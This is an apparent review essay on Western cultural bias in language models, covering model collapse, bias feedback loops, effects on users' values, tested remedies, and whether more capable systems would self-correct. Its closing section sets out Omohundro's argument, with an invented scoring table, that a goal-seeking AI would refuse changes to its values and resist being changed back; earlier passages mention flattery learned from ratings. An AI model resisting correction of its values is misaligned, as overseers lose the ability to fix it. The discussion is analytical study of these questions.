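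In English, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity in the Llama 2 runs, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, survived for 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic grammatical patterns. Rare irregular verbs became regular, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation. If cultural knowledge behaves like grammar, the customs people write about least would disappear first, but the experiment did not test this.

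In the researchers' tests, the share of regular word forms rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. Turkish did not change faster than English, even though Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text. The comparison is rough because the Turkish test covered vowel harmony and the English test covered verbs.

A measure of how consistently similar sentences express similar meanings rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Someone who compared only the first few generations would have predicted the wrong outcome, so a trend is hard to judge from a few models.

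*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, argues that collapse will most affect languages with little text. Their words and viewpoints are already rare in the training data, and developers may fill the shortage with synthetic text that makes the problem worse. This is plausible, but more so for customs and rare expressions than for whole languages. A model asked a question in Amharic will normally answer in Amharic, so sampling doesn't make it replace Amharic with English the way it replaces rice with bread. The bigger danger for Amharic is probably that a modest amount of machine translation could outweigh the little human text that exists.

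### Gender stereotypes over five rounds

*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* draws on Wyllie and colleagues for the idea that collapse erases minority views. They argued in 2024 that training on synthetic data creates feedback loops that amplify bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked such a loop in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 English biographies covering 28 professions, then ran five rounds of training on biographies that the model had written.

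In some runs, the model continued the opening of a human biography, so it wrote only about half the text. In others, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. The team also compared training the same model further each round with starting again from an earlier copy.

To measure bias, they gave the model human biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap in the table summarises how differently the model recognised men and women in the same profession, with zero meaning no difference.

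| Round | Same model, continued biographies | Same model, whole biographies | Fresh copy, continued biographies | Fresh copy, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in the first round in all four set-ups, but the evidence for steady growth after that is weaker. With a fresh copy and continued biographies, nearly all the increase came in round one. With the same model and whole biographies, the gap ended almost where it began, but the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. The gap may have shrunk because the model lost most of what it had learned, including some stereotypes.

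Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before ordinary tests show much damage. The first round supports this, since the knowledge score fell by at most 1.6 points while the gap grew by at least 2.7. A developer who tested only general ability would have missed the change. Other measures of bias gave mixed results. One rose in all four set-ups, but the share of cases in which the model preferred a stereotyped sentence went from 57.8% to between 55.6% and 61.6%.

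The initial training on human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so synthetic text isn't the only thing that can widen it. The study covers only gender bias in English and can't show whether a preference for American family norms would grow in the same way.

### The loop through users

Model output can also affect later models through the people who use it. *Technohybridism* separates the closed loop of model collapse from an open loop in which people or institutions decide which machine-written contributions to keep. People can correct a model's bias, or adopt it and pass it on in their own writing. The open loop could change a community's language even if nobody trained another model.

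In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation with a model changes what people value. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three dilemmas in turn. In one, a person has to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city although their partner likes living where they are. Before writing their advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think and not to recommend anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

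After each dilemma, participants rated on a six-point scale how well descriptions of people with different values fitted them. Those who had talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal interests and away from social ones than those who had read the summary, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference came mostly from self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the groups did not differ reliably.

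The direction of the shift fits the individualist lean that other studies find in models' advice, but putting one's own success first isn't a specifically Western value. All the participants were American, so the study can't show whether models move Nigerians towards American priorities. The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time to think may explain part of the shift. Participants' value profiles did not become more alike in direction.

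The advice people wrote may affect future models more than the brief change in their priorities. Participants' advice shared more words and ideas with the messages they had received from a model than with those the same model had sent another participant about the same dilemma. Someone could therefore post advice online with a model's wording and emphasis, even if their own values are back to normal an hour later.

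A chatbot that tries to change people's minds can have a longer effect. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot told to shift their moral judgements. These chats shifted the judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

### When models choose the training data

Developers also use models to decide which texts are good enough to train on. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) cites two studies of how models judge text. In the first, from 2024, models rated their own writing above that of other models, even when human judges considered the texts equally good. In the second, from 2025, models preferred model-written text to human text.

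A judge with this preference reduces the share of human data in the loop. Suppose half the available text comes from people, and a judge keeps 80% of the model-written texts but only 60% of the human ones. The human share falls from 50% to 43%. In the breakfast example, rice would then settle at 6.1% of the training data instead of 6.8%. This loss is modest, but the calculation assumes the judge treats rice and bread equally. If it also favors typical breakfasts, rice's share will fall further.

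AI judges can also slow collapse. In one version of their experiment, Guo and colleagues had a larger Llama model score each passage on whether a reader could understand it, answer questions about it and summarise it, then kept the best 70%. Over ten generations, the share of regular word forms in English rose only to 71%, compared with 87% without the judge. Consistency between form and meaning also held up, which did not happen when they kept a random 70%. The judge preserved structure that helped passages score well. Clear text about a generic wedding would pass these tests easily, so a developer who wanted to preserve cultural variety would presumably need a judge that rewards it.

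### The claim that biases compound

Marin-Llobet and colleagues make the strongest claim about successors. They argue that people adopt a model's biases, that these people's biased decisions enter the next model's training data, and that "each new model embodies these distortions more deeply than the last".

They have experimental evidence for the first step, in which people adopt a model's bias. They cite no study for the later steps, in which those people's decisions enter the training data and make the next model more biased. In the experiment, which tested hiring decisions, people who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

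They do cite five papers for the separate claim that many biases have increased with each generation of models. Two of these papers concern hidden associations in models that give unbiased answers to direct questions. The other three concern judgements about speakers of African American English, judgements based on faces, and biases towards invented social groups. Comparing models can show that newer or larger ones are more biased, but not that they learned the bias from earlier models. Testing that would require training the same successor with and without its predecessor's output. The papers also study social groups, not the values of different countries. In the survey of everyday norms, which did compare countries, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 showed no clear change.

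The contrast between open and hidden bias may still matter for culture. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models to answer direct questions fairly but leaves biased associations in place. In the dialect study, models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when given the same content in African American English and in standard English, they more often assigned lower-status jobs and death sentences to the African American English speakers. A Western lean could likewise shrink on questionnaires while growing in stories and advice.

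*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasting, suggests a simpler explanation for why successive models share biases. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors were highly correlated (0.77 on average).

Spiro then compared the models with human forecasters in five subject areas. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, people's errors followed a similar pattern (a correlation of 0.87). On technology, for example, people overestimated the probability of events by 25.0 percentage points on average, and the models by 24.9. People could not have learned these errors from ChatGPT, so Spiro concludes that the models inherited them from human writing. If so, a new model trained on the same writing could make the same errors without learning from an older model.

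The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A correlation across only five subjects can easily arise by chance (p = 0.053), and on health questions people's forecasts were slightly too low while the models' were 12.1 points too high. Spiro also calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because they faced the same outcomes. This probably inflates the measured similarity both among models and between models and people.

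Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, which explained most of the change. The rest was too small to distinguish from zero, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to follow the models than an ordinary user has when asking about an unfamiliar subject.

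## Can the bias be removed, and what should replace it?

Developers can make a model's answers less Western, but most remedies tested so far improve the answers for some countries and barely change or worsen them for others. Developers also have to repeat, or at least retest, many of these remedies with each new model. Before choosing a remedy, they have to decide what a better answer would be, because a model that stops giving American answers will lean some other way.

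### Possible targets

Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether he should smack his son for lying. The chatbot could answer as most people in his society would. It could set out the range of reasonable views and leave the decision to him. Or it could apply common principles, such as children's rights, wherever he lives.

Researchers who want models to serve people with many different values call their goal pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, distinguish three versions of it. They use the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets:

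- **Overton pluralism** means covering the positions that people actually defend, such as more car-free streets, more with exemptions, or no change.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a viewpoint that someone specifies, such as that of people with limited mobility.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people do. If half the residents want more car-free streets, so should half of the model's answers.

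Each version also requires a decision about whose views count. A country is often too large a unit. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) collected answers from five regions of India to questions about everyday customs, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. Eight leading models answered 13.4–20.9% of the region-specific questions correctly. When the models had to choose a region, they picked Central and North India 30–40% more often than expected. A model told to answer as Indians do may therefore describe customs that hold only in some regions.

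National averages can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a population split into two equal groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50%. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises two further problems with copying the distribution of opinion, which is partly shaped by inequality and changes over time.

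### Do less Western models respect human rights less?

Making a model less Western could conceivably make its answers less consistent with human rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* with five models, including BLOOM, a research model trained on 46 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen. The models answered World Values Survey questions, and three AI judges checked every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges flagged it as conflicting with an article.

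The first column of figures below averages five rank correlations, one for each part of the WEIRD label. A higher number means the model's answers were closer to those of more Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. The other columns show the share of answers that violated each document.

| Model | Similarity to WEIRD countries | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
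|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That is true only when they are compared with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was just as WEIRD as GPT-4 but had almost the same violation rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration. Averaged over all four documents, BLOOM had fewer violations (14.3%) than GPT-3.5 (14.7%) or Llama-3 (15.8%). GPT-4 may have done best because it was the most capable model or had more safety training, rather than because it was Western.

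The scoring also has problems. GPT-4 said that authorities "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running, and the judges counted this as a violation, although it describes an abuse without approving of it. The judges agreed with human classifications on 91% of 150 sampled answers. But only about one answer in seven counted as a violation, so a judge that never found any would have been right about 86% of the time.

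Some individual answers are still worrying. BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5, one of the most WEIRD models, agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. People in less WEIRD countries gave such answers more often, so a model that copied local opinion exactly would sometimes give them too. The study shows that matching local opinion can conflict with respecting human rights, but not that less Western models generally respect human rights less.

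### Should a model copy the majority?

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that models should not adopt whatever values prevail locally, because many of the values missing from today's models are harmful. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries most do. Well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model that helped people bribe officials wherever bribery is normal would help perpetuate it.

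The argument applies to rich countries too. In one survey, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. People also reward behaviour they say they don't want. Users say they value honesty but tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on ratings teaches a model to flatter.

Kazeev and Phan propose that a model should aim for competence, meaning advice that works, subject to limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no culture's preferences can override. Within those limits, it should adapt freely to local conventions, such as dietary defaults and forms of address, and should adapt its advice to genuine differences in values, such as how much adult children owe their parents.

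They anticipate the objection that this floor is itself Western. They reply that each part of it can be tested without relying on popular opinion, by checking claims against the facts and advice against its results.

This works for the question about smacking, because evidence that physical punishment harms children bears on whether the advice is competent. It works less well for some of their other examples. Kazeev and Phan allow a model to adapt when no outside test shows that one side is right, and they say there is no such test for values such as gender roles. By that rule, a model could adopt local gender roles, yet they object to reproducing misogyny. Accuracy can stop a model from calling homosexuality a disease, but it doesn't determine whether the model should support a same-sex couple. Human rights principles resolve such questions more directly, but they are the kind of value commitment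 the floor was meant to avoid.

Advocates of pluralism can reply that copying the majority is only one version of their goal. As Kazeev and Phan acknowledge, leading pluralist proposals already exclude hateful and unreasonable answers. Overton pluralism also ignores how common a view is, so the father would hear the views of people in his own country who oppose smacking. An answer based on the local majority would leave those views out. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and still overlook substantial disagreement within it.

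Researchers have tested Overton pluralism the least. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that state both a pluralist aim and the group of people it refers to. Counting some papers more than once, they list 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only four for Overton. None of the four compares countries. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to present several perspectives. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can cover many views across all its conversations and still give in to each user who pushes back.

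Both sides accept limits and want models to adapt within them, so they are closer than their slogans suggest. The right target probably depends on the kind of bias. A drug dose should be correct everywhere, and a story set in Gujarat should feature snacks that people eat there. Advice about ageing parents should probably reflect the user's situation and the range of reasonable views, while advice about violence within a family should follow the same principle everywhere.

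### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a model in its instructions which country or culture to answer for. Anyone can do this without retraining the model. The map study by Tao and colleagues also tested it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that cultural prompting brought later GPT models closer to local values for 71–81% of countries.

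Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested the effect of naming a country on eight models' answers to a 24-question survey. Each model answered the survey 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. The researchers converted the answers into six scores, including individualism and respect for hierarchy, and added up the differences from each country's published scores.

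When no country was named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total over the six countries fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. The eighth model, Llama 3.1, moved further from five of the six countries it was told to represent, and its total distance rose 27%.

The models' combined distance fell by 22% for India and 17% for China, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to answer for France, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. The models seem to represent Western countries fairly generically, so they can serve French users poorly too. The distances depend partly on constants that the researchers added to centre each score, so the order of the countries is less certain than the direction a model moved.

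Cultural prompting can also replace an American default with a stereotype. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers the most from country to country, and Luther and Brown think the changes were too large. In earlier work by Durmus and colleagues, naming a country led models to justify their answers with stereotypes.

The same instruction may have a different effect on a new model. When prompted, GPT-4 had the smallest total distance of all eight models (668), while neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5 was among the best three. The instruction also probably doesn't remove the model's own bias. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2025 study by Han and colleagues, which found that values set by a prompt work through different internal mechanisms from the values a model has without one.

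### Asking for a forecast

A developer can instead ask the model to predict what people in a country, such as Egypt, would say. The model then doesn't have to adopt an Egyptian persona or infer whether an Egyptian user wants an Egyptian answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compared these approaches on 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country.

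They asked each question in the local language in four ways: with no country mentioned, after the sentence "I am from Egypt", with an instruction to answer as if from Egypt, and with a request to predict how someone from Egypt would answer. They then measured how much closer each answer was to the survey responses than the model's plain English answer. The table shows this improvement as a percentage of the original distance.

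| Model | Local language only | User names country | Model plays a persona | Model makes a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Forecasting worked best for three of the four models and made no difference for Claude. The percentages understate how good the forecasts were because each model gave one answer per prompt, while people's answers covered several options. Even a perfect forecaster's answers would still have differed from the survey results. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions.

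Most of the improvement came from a few well-known differences, especially religion. The models did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high level of trust in China. Forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States were barely better than the plain answers, and Qwen's were worse. The models seem to predict broad contrasts between countries better than finer ones.

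Forecasting draws on what a model has learned about a society and doesn't change the model's own values, so it is useful for a researcher or a company that wants to know what Egyptians think. It is riskier as a basis for advice, because a woman who asks whether to give up her job would hear what the average person in her country thinks. This remedy could improve without any new work if later models forecast better, although the norms study found no clear progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

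### A debate between cultural personas

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which copies of one model play five people: a Westerner, an East Asian, an African, a Middle Easterner and a South Asian. Each persona answers a question, reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground. The model then combines the five revised answers into one. An answer about food that would otherwise mention only hotpot or roast chicken can then also include *mansaf*, a Jordanian lamb dish, and *ugali*, an East African maize porridge.

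The team wrote 100 questions about food, festivals, manners, habits and traditions, each in English and Chinese. Eight AI judges labelled every answer as unbiased or as leaning towards a region. With GPT-4o in English, the average share of unbiased answers rose from 47.6% to 57.6%. When a panel of judges with different cultural personas voted, the share rose from 69% to 86%. Ties in that vote counted as "no bias", which tends to raise the scores.

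The judges disagreed so much that the average means little.

| Judge | Direct answer, "no bias" | After debate, "no bias" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 93.9% |
| Qwen-32B | 51.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama-70B | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Mistral | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| GLM4 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 21.0% |

Four judges found a clear improvement, three found almost none, and one found that the debate made bias worse. The improvement was largest when the judge was GPT-4o, which had written the answers.

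The method also assumes that the best answer favours no culture. Such an answer suits a student who wants an overview of wedding customs, but someone in Nairobi who asks what to cook tonight may want a recipe for ugali. Asking in Chinese moved the bias towards East Asia rather than removing it.

A debate takes eleven model calls, compared with one for a direct answer, and leaves the underlying model unchanged. A developer could avoid running a debate for every question by training the next model on the final answers, though Tan and colleagues did not test this. Other experiments suggest it could work, since student models acquired a preference for cats that their teacher had only from its instructions.

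### Using agreement between answers

A model may know something in one language and fail to use it in another. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and separated their general skill in a language from their knowledge of its culture. The models were generally more skilled in English, but almost all had better access to local knowledge in the local language. This fits the norms study, where asking in the local language helped modestly.

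Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, tried to move knowledge between languages without any human answers:

1. The model answers a cultural question several times in English and several times in the local language.
2. A program measures how similar the answers within each language are to one another.
3. The most typical answer from the more consistent language becomes the correct answer.
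4. After translation, the model trains on this answer in its less consistent language.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,007 such examples, plus some general ones. On a test of everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions, average accuracy in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, and it improved in every region. Accuracy also rose to 55.9% when the program picked the answers at random, so about two of those five points came from other parts of the training.

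In local languages, average accuracy stayed at about 46%, but the change varied by language. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 72.3% for Spain, but fell from 16.6% to 13.4% in Assamese, from 28.6% to 25.1% in Sundanese and from 24.6% to 21.3% in Hausa, even though the method helped with questions about Nigeria asked in English. Soegeng and colleagues attribute these three losses to a lack of examples, since each language made up less than 1% of the cultural training data.

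Consistent answers can also be wrong. A model that always gives the same cliché about a country would pass the consistency check, and training would then spread the cliché to a second language. The procedure changes how well a model can use its knowledge, but it wasn't designed to change the model's values. A developer can repeat it on each new model without collecting new human answers.

### Fine-tuning on survey data

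Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct how a model represents particular groups. They divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They asked models how important God is to a member of each group, from 1 to 10, and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the survey answers.

Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, did worst on five American groups. The researchers fine-tuned it on those groups' most common answers to 236 other survey questions, none of them about religion. Training took 14 minutes and reduced the error on the question about God for all five groups, by an average of 16.8%.

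The error for Chinese groups rose by an average of 50.2%, and 20 of the 23 groups got worse. The error for Slovak groups fell by 10.4%, although they were not in the training data. Bielik had apparently learned to give higher numbers to everyone, which made its answers more accurate for the more religious Americans and Slovaks but less accurate for the Chinese, 52% of whom had chosen 1. The five groups with the largest errors were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average over all the groups outside the training data showed no statistically significant change, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the larger errors for Chinese groups.

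The same method failed with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Training on five Chinese groups increased its error for those groups by 13.9%. The study evaluated only one question in three countries, so it can't establish how often such side effects occur, but it shows why developers should check groups that a correction was not meant to affect.

This training changes a model's weights, so the correction persists without a special prompt. But the correction is a LoRA adapter for one particular model, so a new model would need its own. Even a successor built on the corrected model might lose the correction, since later training can revive a preference that earlier training hid.

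### More varied raters and written principles

If a chatbot learned American preferences from American raters, hiring raters elsewhere could just replace one majority with another. Suppose 70% of American raters and 30% of Nigerian raters prefer refusing a relative's request directly to evading it tactfully. With 80 Americans and 20 Nigerians, 62% of the ratings favour the direct answer. In the idealised calculation for reward training with a weak penalty (β = 0.1), a chatbot that initially gave each answer half the time would then give the direct one 99% of the time.

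With 40 Americans and 60 Nigerians, 46% of the ratings favour the direct answer, and the chatbot gives it 17% of the time. The chatbot now usually gives the other answer, but Americans and Nigerians still get the same mixture. To serve both groups, the reward would have to depend on the user's situation, or favour answers that mention both options. Adding raters from more countries also wouldn't stop the chatbot from flattering users if people everywhere prefer to hear that they are right.

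There is little direct evidence on using more varied raters, but a related approach has had some success. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe work by Huang and colleagues, who trained a model to follow principles gathered from the public. Bias fell on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, the stereotype test, while general knowledge scores stayed within 0.1% of the original model's. Since BBQ is about American society, the result may not apply to differences between countries.

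Ratings and written principles should both be easier to reuse than a fine-tuned model. A company can train its next model on the same ratings, although raters gave them to an older model's answers. Written principles are even easier to reuse, and outsiders can read and dispute them. They are also better suited to training a model to follow common principles than to training it to reflect local opinion.

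### Regional data and regional models

The most thorough remedy is to change the pretraining data. Few countries can afford to build a leading model from scratch, so most regional projects continue pretraining an existing model on local text. Latin America's Latam-GPT, for example, is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English, according to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* reports that its training data includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian textbooks. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that Chile launched the model in February 2026 to counter bias in an industry centred on the United States.

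Such training can greatly improve language skills. AI Singapore's SEA-LION models cover Southeast Asian languages, and the table shows their average scores on SEA-HELM, a regional test, before and after adaptation. The first two rows come from *SEA-LION* (2025) and the last two from *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The later figures also include post-training, so scores are comparable only within each row.

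| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 41.5 | 48.7 |
| Nemotron 3 30B (Nvidia) | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron 3 120B (Nvidia) | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Before any regional training, Gemma 2 scored as well as the regionally adapted Llama 3.1. A regional model can therefore lose its advantage as soon as a better general model comes out.

Cultural knowledge and values have proved harder to improve. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones, using national surveys and questions about local practices. According to a summary in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the Indian models matched local norms no better than the global ones. Prompting and regional fine-tuning did not fix this and sometimes damaged cultural knowledge a model already had. *Assessing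 Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports cases where home-grown models did much worse than foreign ones on the home country's language and culture.

Wedgwood and colleagues found the same in their forecasting test. The Arabic model Jais moved slightly away from the survey answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans, while all four large general models moved closer. India's Airavata improved about as much as Claude on Indian questions but only a third as much as GPT-5.4. These regional models are far smaller than the models they were compared with, so the comparisons show what a user would get today but not how the same local text would affect a larger model.

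*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their home countries. However, it relies on synthetic labels to score the values in each answer, and its conclusion conflicts with Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese models also answer more like Americans.

Local pretraining text may have little effect on values because it is a small part of what the model has read. Post-training can then move the model back towards familiar answers. SEA-LION-v4.8 goes through supervised fine-tuning and then distillation, in which a student model can also pick up its teacher's preferences. Building a model at home doesn't guarantee equal performance across languages either. Brookings cites Switzerland's Apertus as proof that a country can build its own model, but in the exam study Apertus did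 better in English than in the original languages.

The adapted model doesn't carry over to the next generation, but the collected text remains useful for every later model. AI Singapore has had to repeat its training each time it changed base models, from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and then to Nemotron 3. *OpenSeal* (2026) puts the training for version 4 at about 500 billion tokens for the Gemma model and 100 billion for the Qwen one. If the largest developers added the collected text to their own pretraining data, their later models could learn from it without a separate regional project. The results from India suggest that this would improve knowledge and fluency more reliably than values.

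## Would a far more capable system correct its own biases?

A far more capable system would probably correct many of its factual errors about other societies, at least where it can find evidence. Greater ability alone gives it no reason to revise its values, and may help it keep them. Nobody can test such a system yet, so most of the arguments are philosophical. They usually assume the system has stable goals, an assumption that experiments on current models only partly support.

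### Reasons to expect self-correction

A good reasoner takes account of where its evidence comes from. Suppose a system has read 1,000 passages about whether adults should house their ageing parents, 900 from the United States and 100 from Nigeria. If 30% of the American passages and 80% of the Nigerian ones say yes, then 35% of all the passages do. A system that notices the imbalance and gives the two countries equal weight gets 55%. Pollsters routinely reweight their samples this way.

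Reweighting helps with only some kinds of bias. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) distinguishes sampling bias, which comes from unrepresentative data, from inductive bias, which comes from assumptions in the learning method. A method that can fit only straight lines will get a curve wrong however much data it receives. The paper also describes systemic bias, where the data accurately reflect an unfair society. The most accurate model may then reproduce the unfairness.

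A system could also look for evidence it doesn't have. In active learning, an algorithm helps choose its own training data. Developers rarely use this method, according to Bridewell and colleagues, but a far more capable system might interview or survey people in Lagos.

People are the main precedent for self-correction, since many give up prejudices they grew up with. People can also reflect on themselves in a way that nearly all AI systems cannot. But reasoning is only one cause of such changes. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make values permanent, also lists ageing, social pressure and physical conditions such as hunger as causes. Someone who drops a prejudice after moving to a new city may have heard better arguments, or may just want to fit in. A machine with no need to fit in might change its values less than people do.

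A more ambitious hope rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If that view is right, good reasoners who start with different values might reach the same conclusions, as they do in mathematics. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that institutions which keep investigating philosophical questions might all end up behaving similarly. For this to remove Western bias, moral truths would have to exist, and the system would have to discover them and act on them. Those truths might support some Western values and contradict others.

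### Can intelligence and goals vary independently?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a reason to doubt that a system would act on moral truths. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. The thesis requires only that the system's actions reliably promote some outcome, not that it has feelings or consciousness.

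Suppose two systems both understand family life in Lagos perfectly, but one aims to make its users more independent and the other aims to keep their families together. They would agree about what will happen if a user moves abroad, but give opposite advice. Making them more intelligent would make each better at pursuing its own aim.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist, that people able to build human-level AI could give it any goal, and that they could do the same with any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

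A moral realist can reply that fully understanding a moral truth includes feeling moved to act on it. On this view, a system that felt no such motivation would not fully understand the truth, however good it was at engineering. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether moral knowledge motivates in this way, and progress in AI has not settled the question.

Even if the thesis is correct, it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A real successor's goals would depend on how developers train it. The thesis therefore undermines the claim that intelligence guarantees correction, but it isn't evidence that a Western tilt will persist.

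### Why a system might protect its values

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all goal-seeking systems would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes. They would do so because a system judges any proposed change by its current values. A robot that values only chess would resist a change that made it value draughts too, because it would then play less chess.

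The same reasoning applies to a system that gives advice. Suppose it puts 70% of the weight on its users' independence and 30% on family duty, and someone proposes swapping the two weights. The table shows invented scores for the results of its advice with and without the swap.

| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8 | 4 |
| Family duty | 3 | 9 |
| Total by the present weights (70/30) | 6.5 | 5.5 |
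| Total by the new weights (30/70) | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The system refuses the change because its present weights give a higher score to staying as it is. If someone made the change anyway, the altered system would refuse to change back. Neither version has reasoned badly, and a more capable system would only predict the scores more accurately.

The result is different if the system also values having weights that people would endorse after discussing them. If it expected people to endorse the swap, and gave their endorsement more than one extra point, it would accept.

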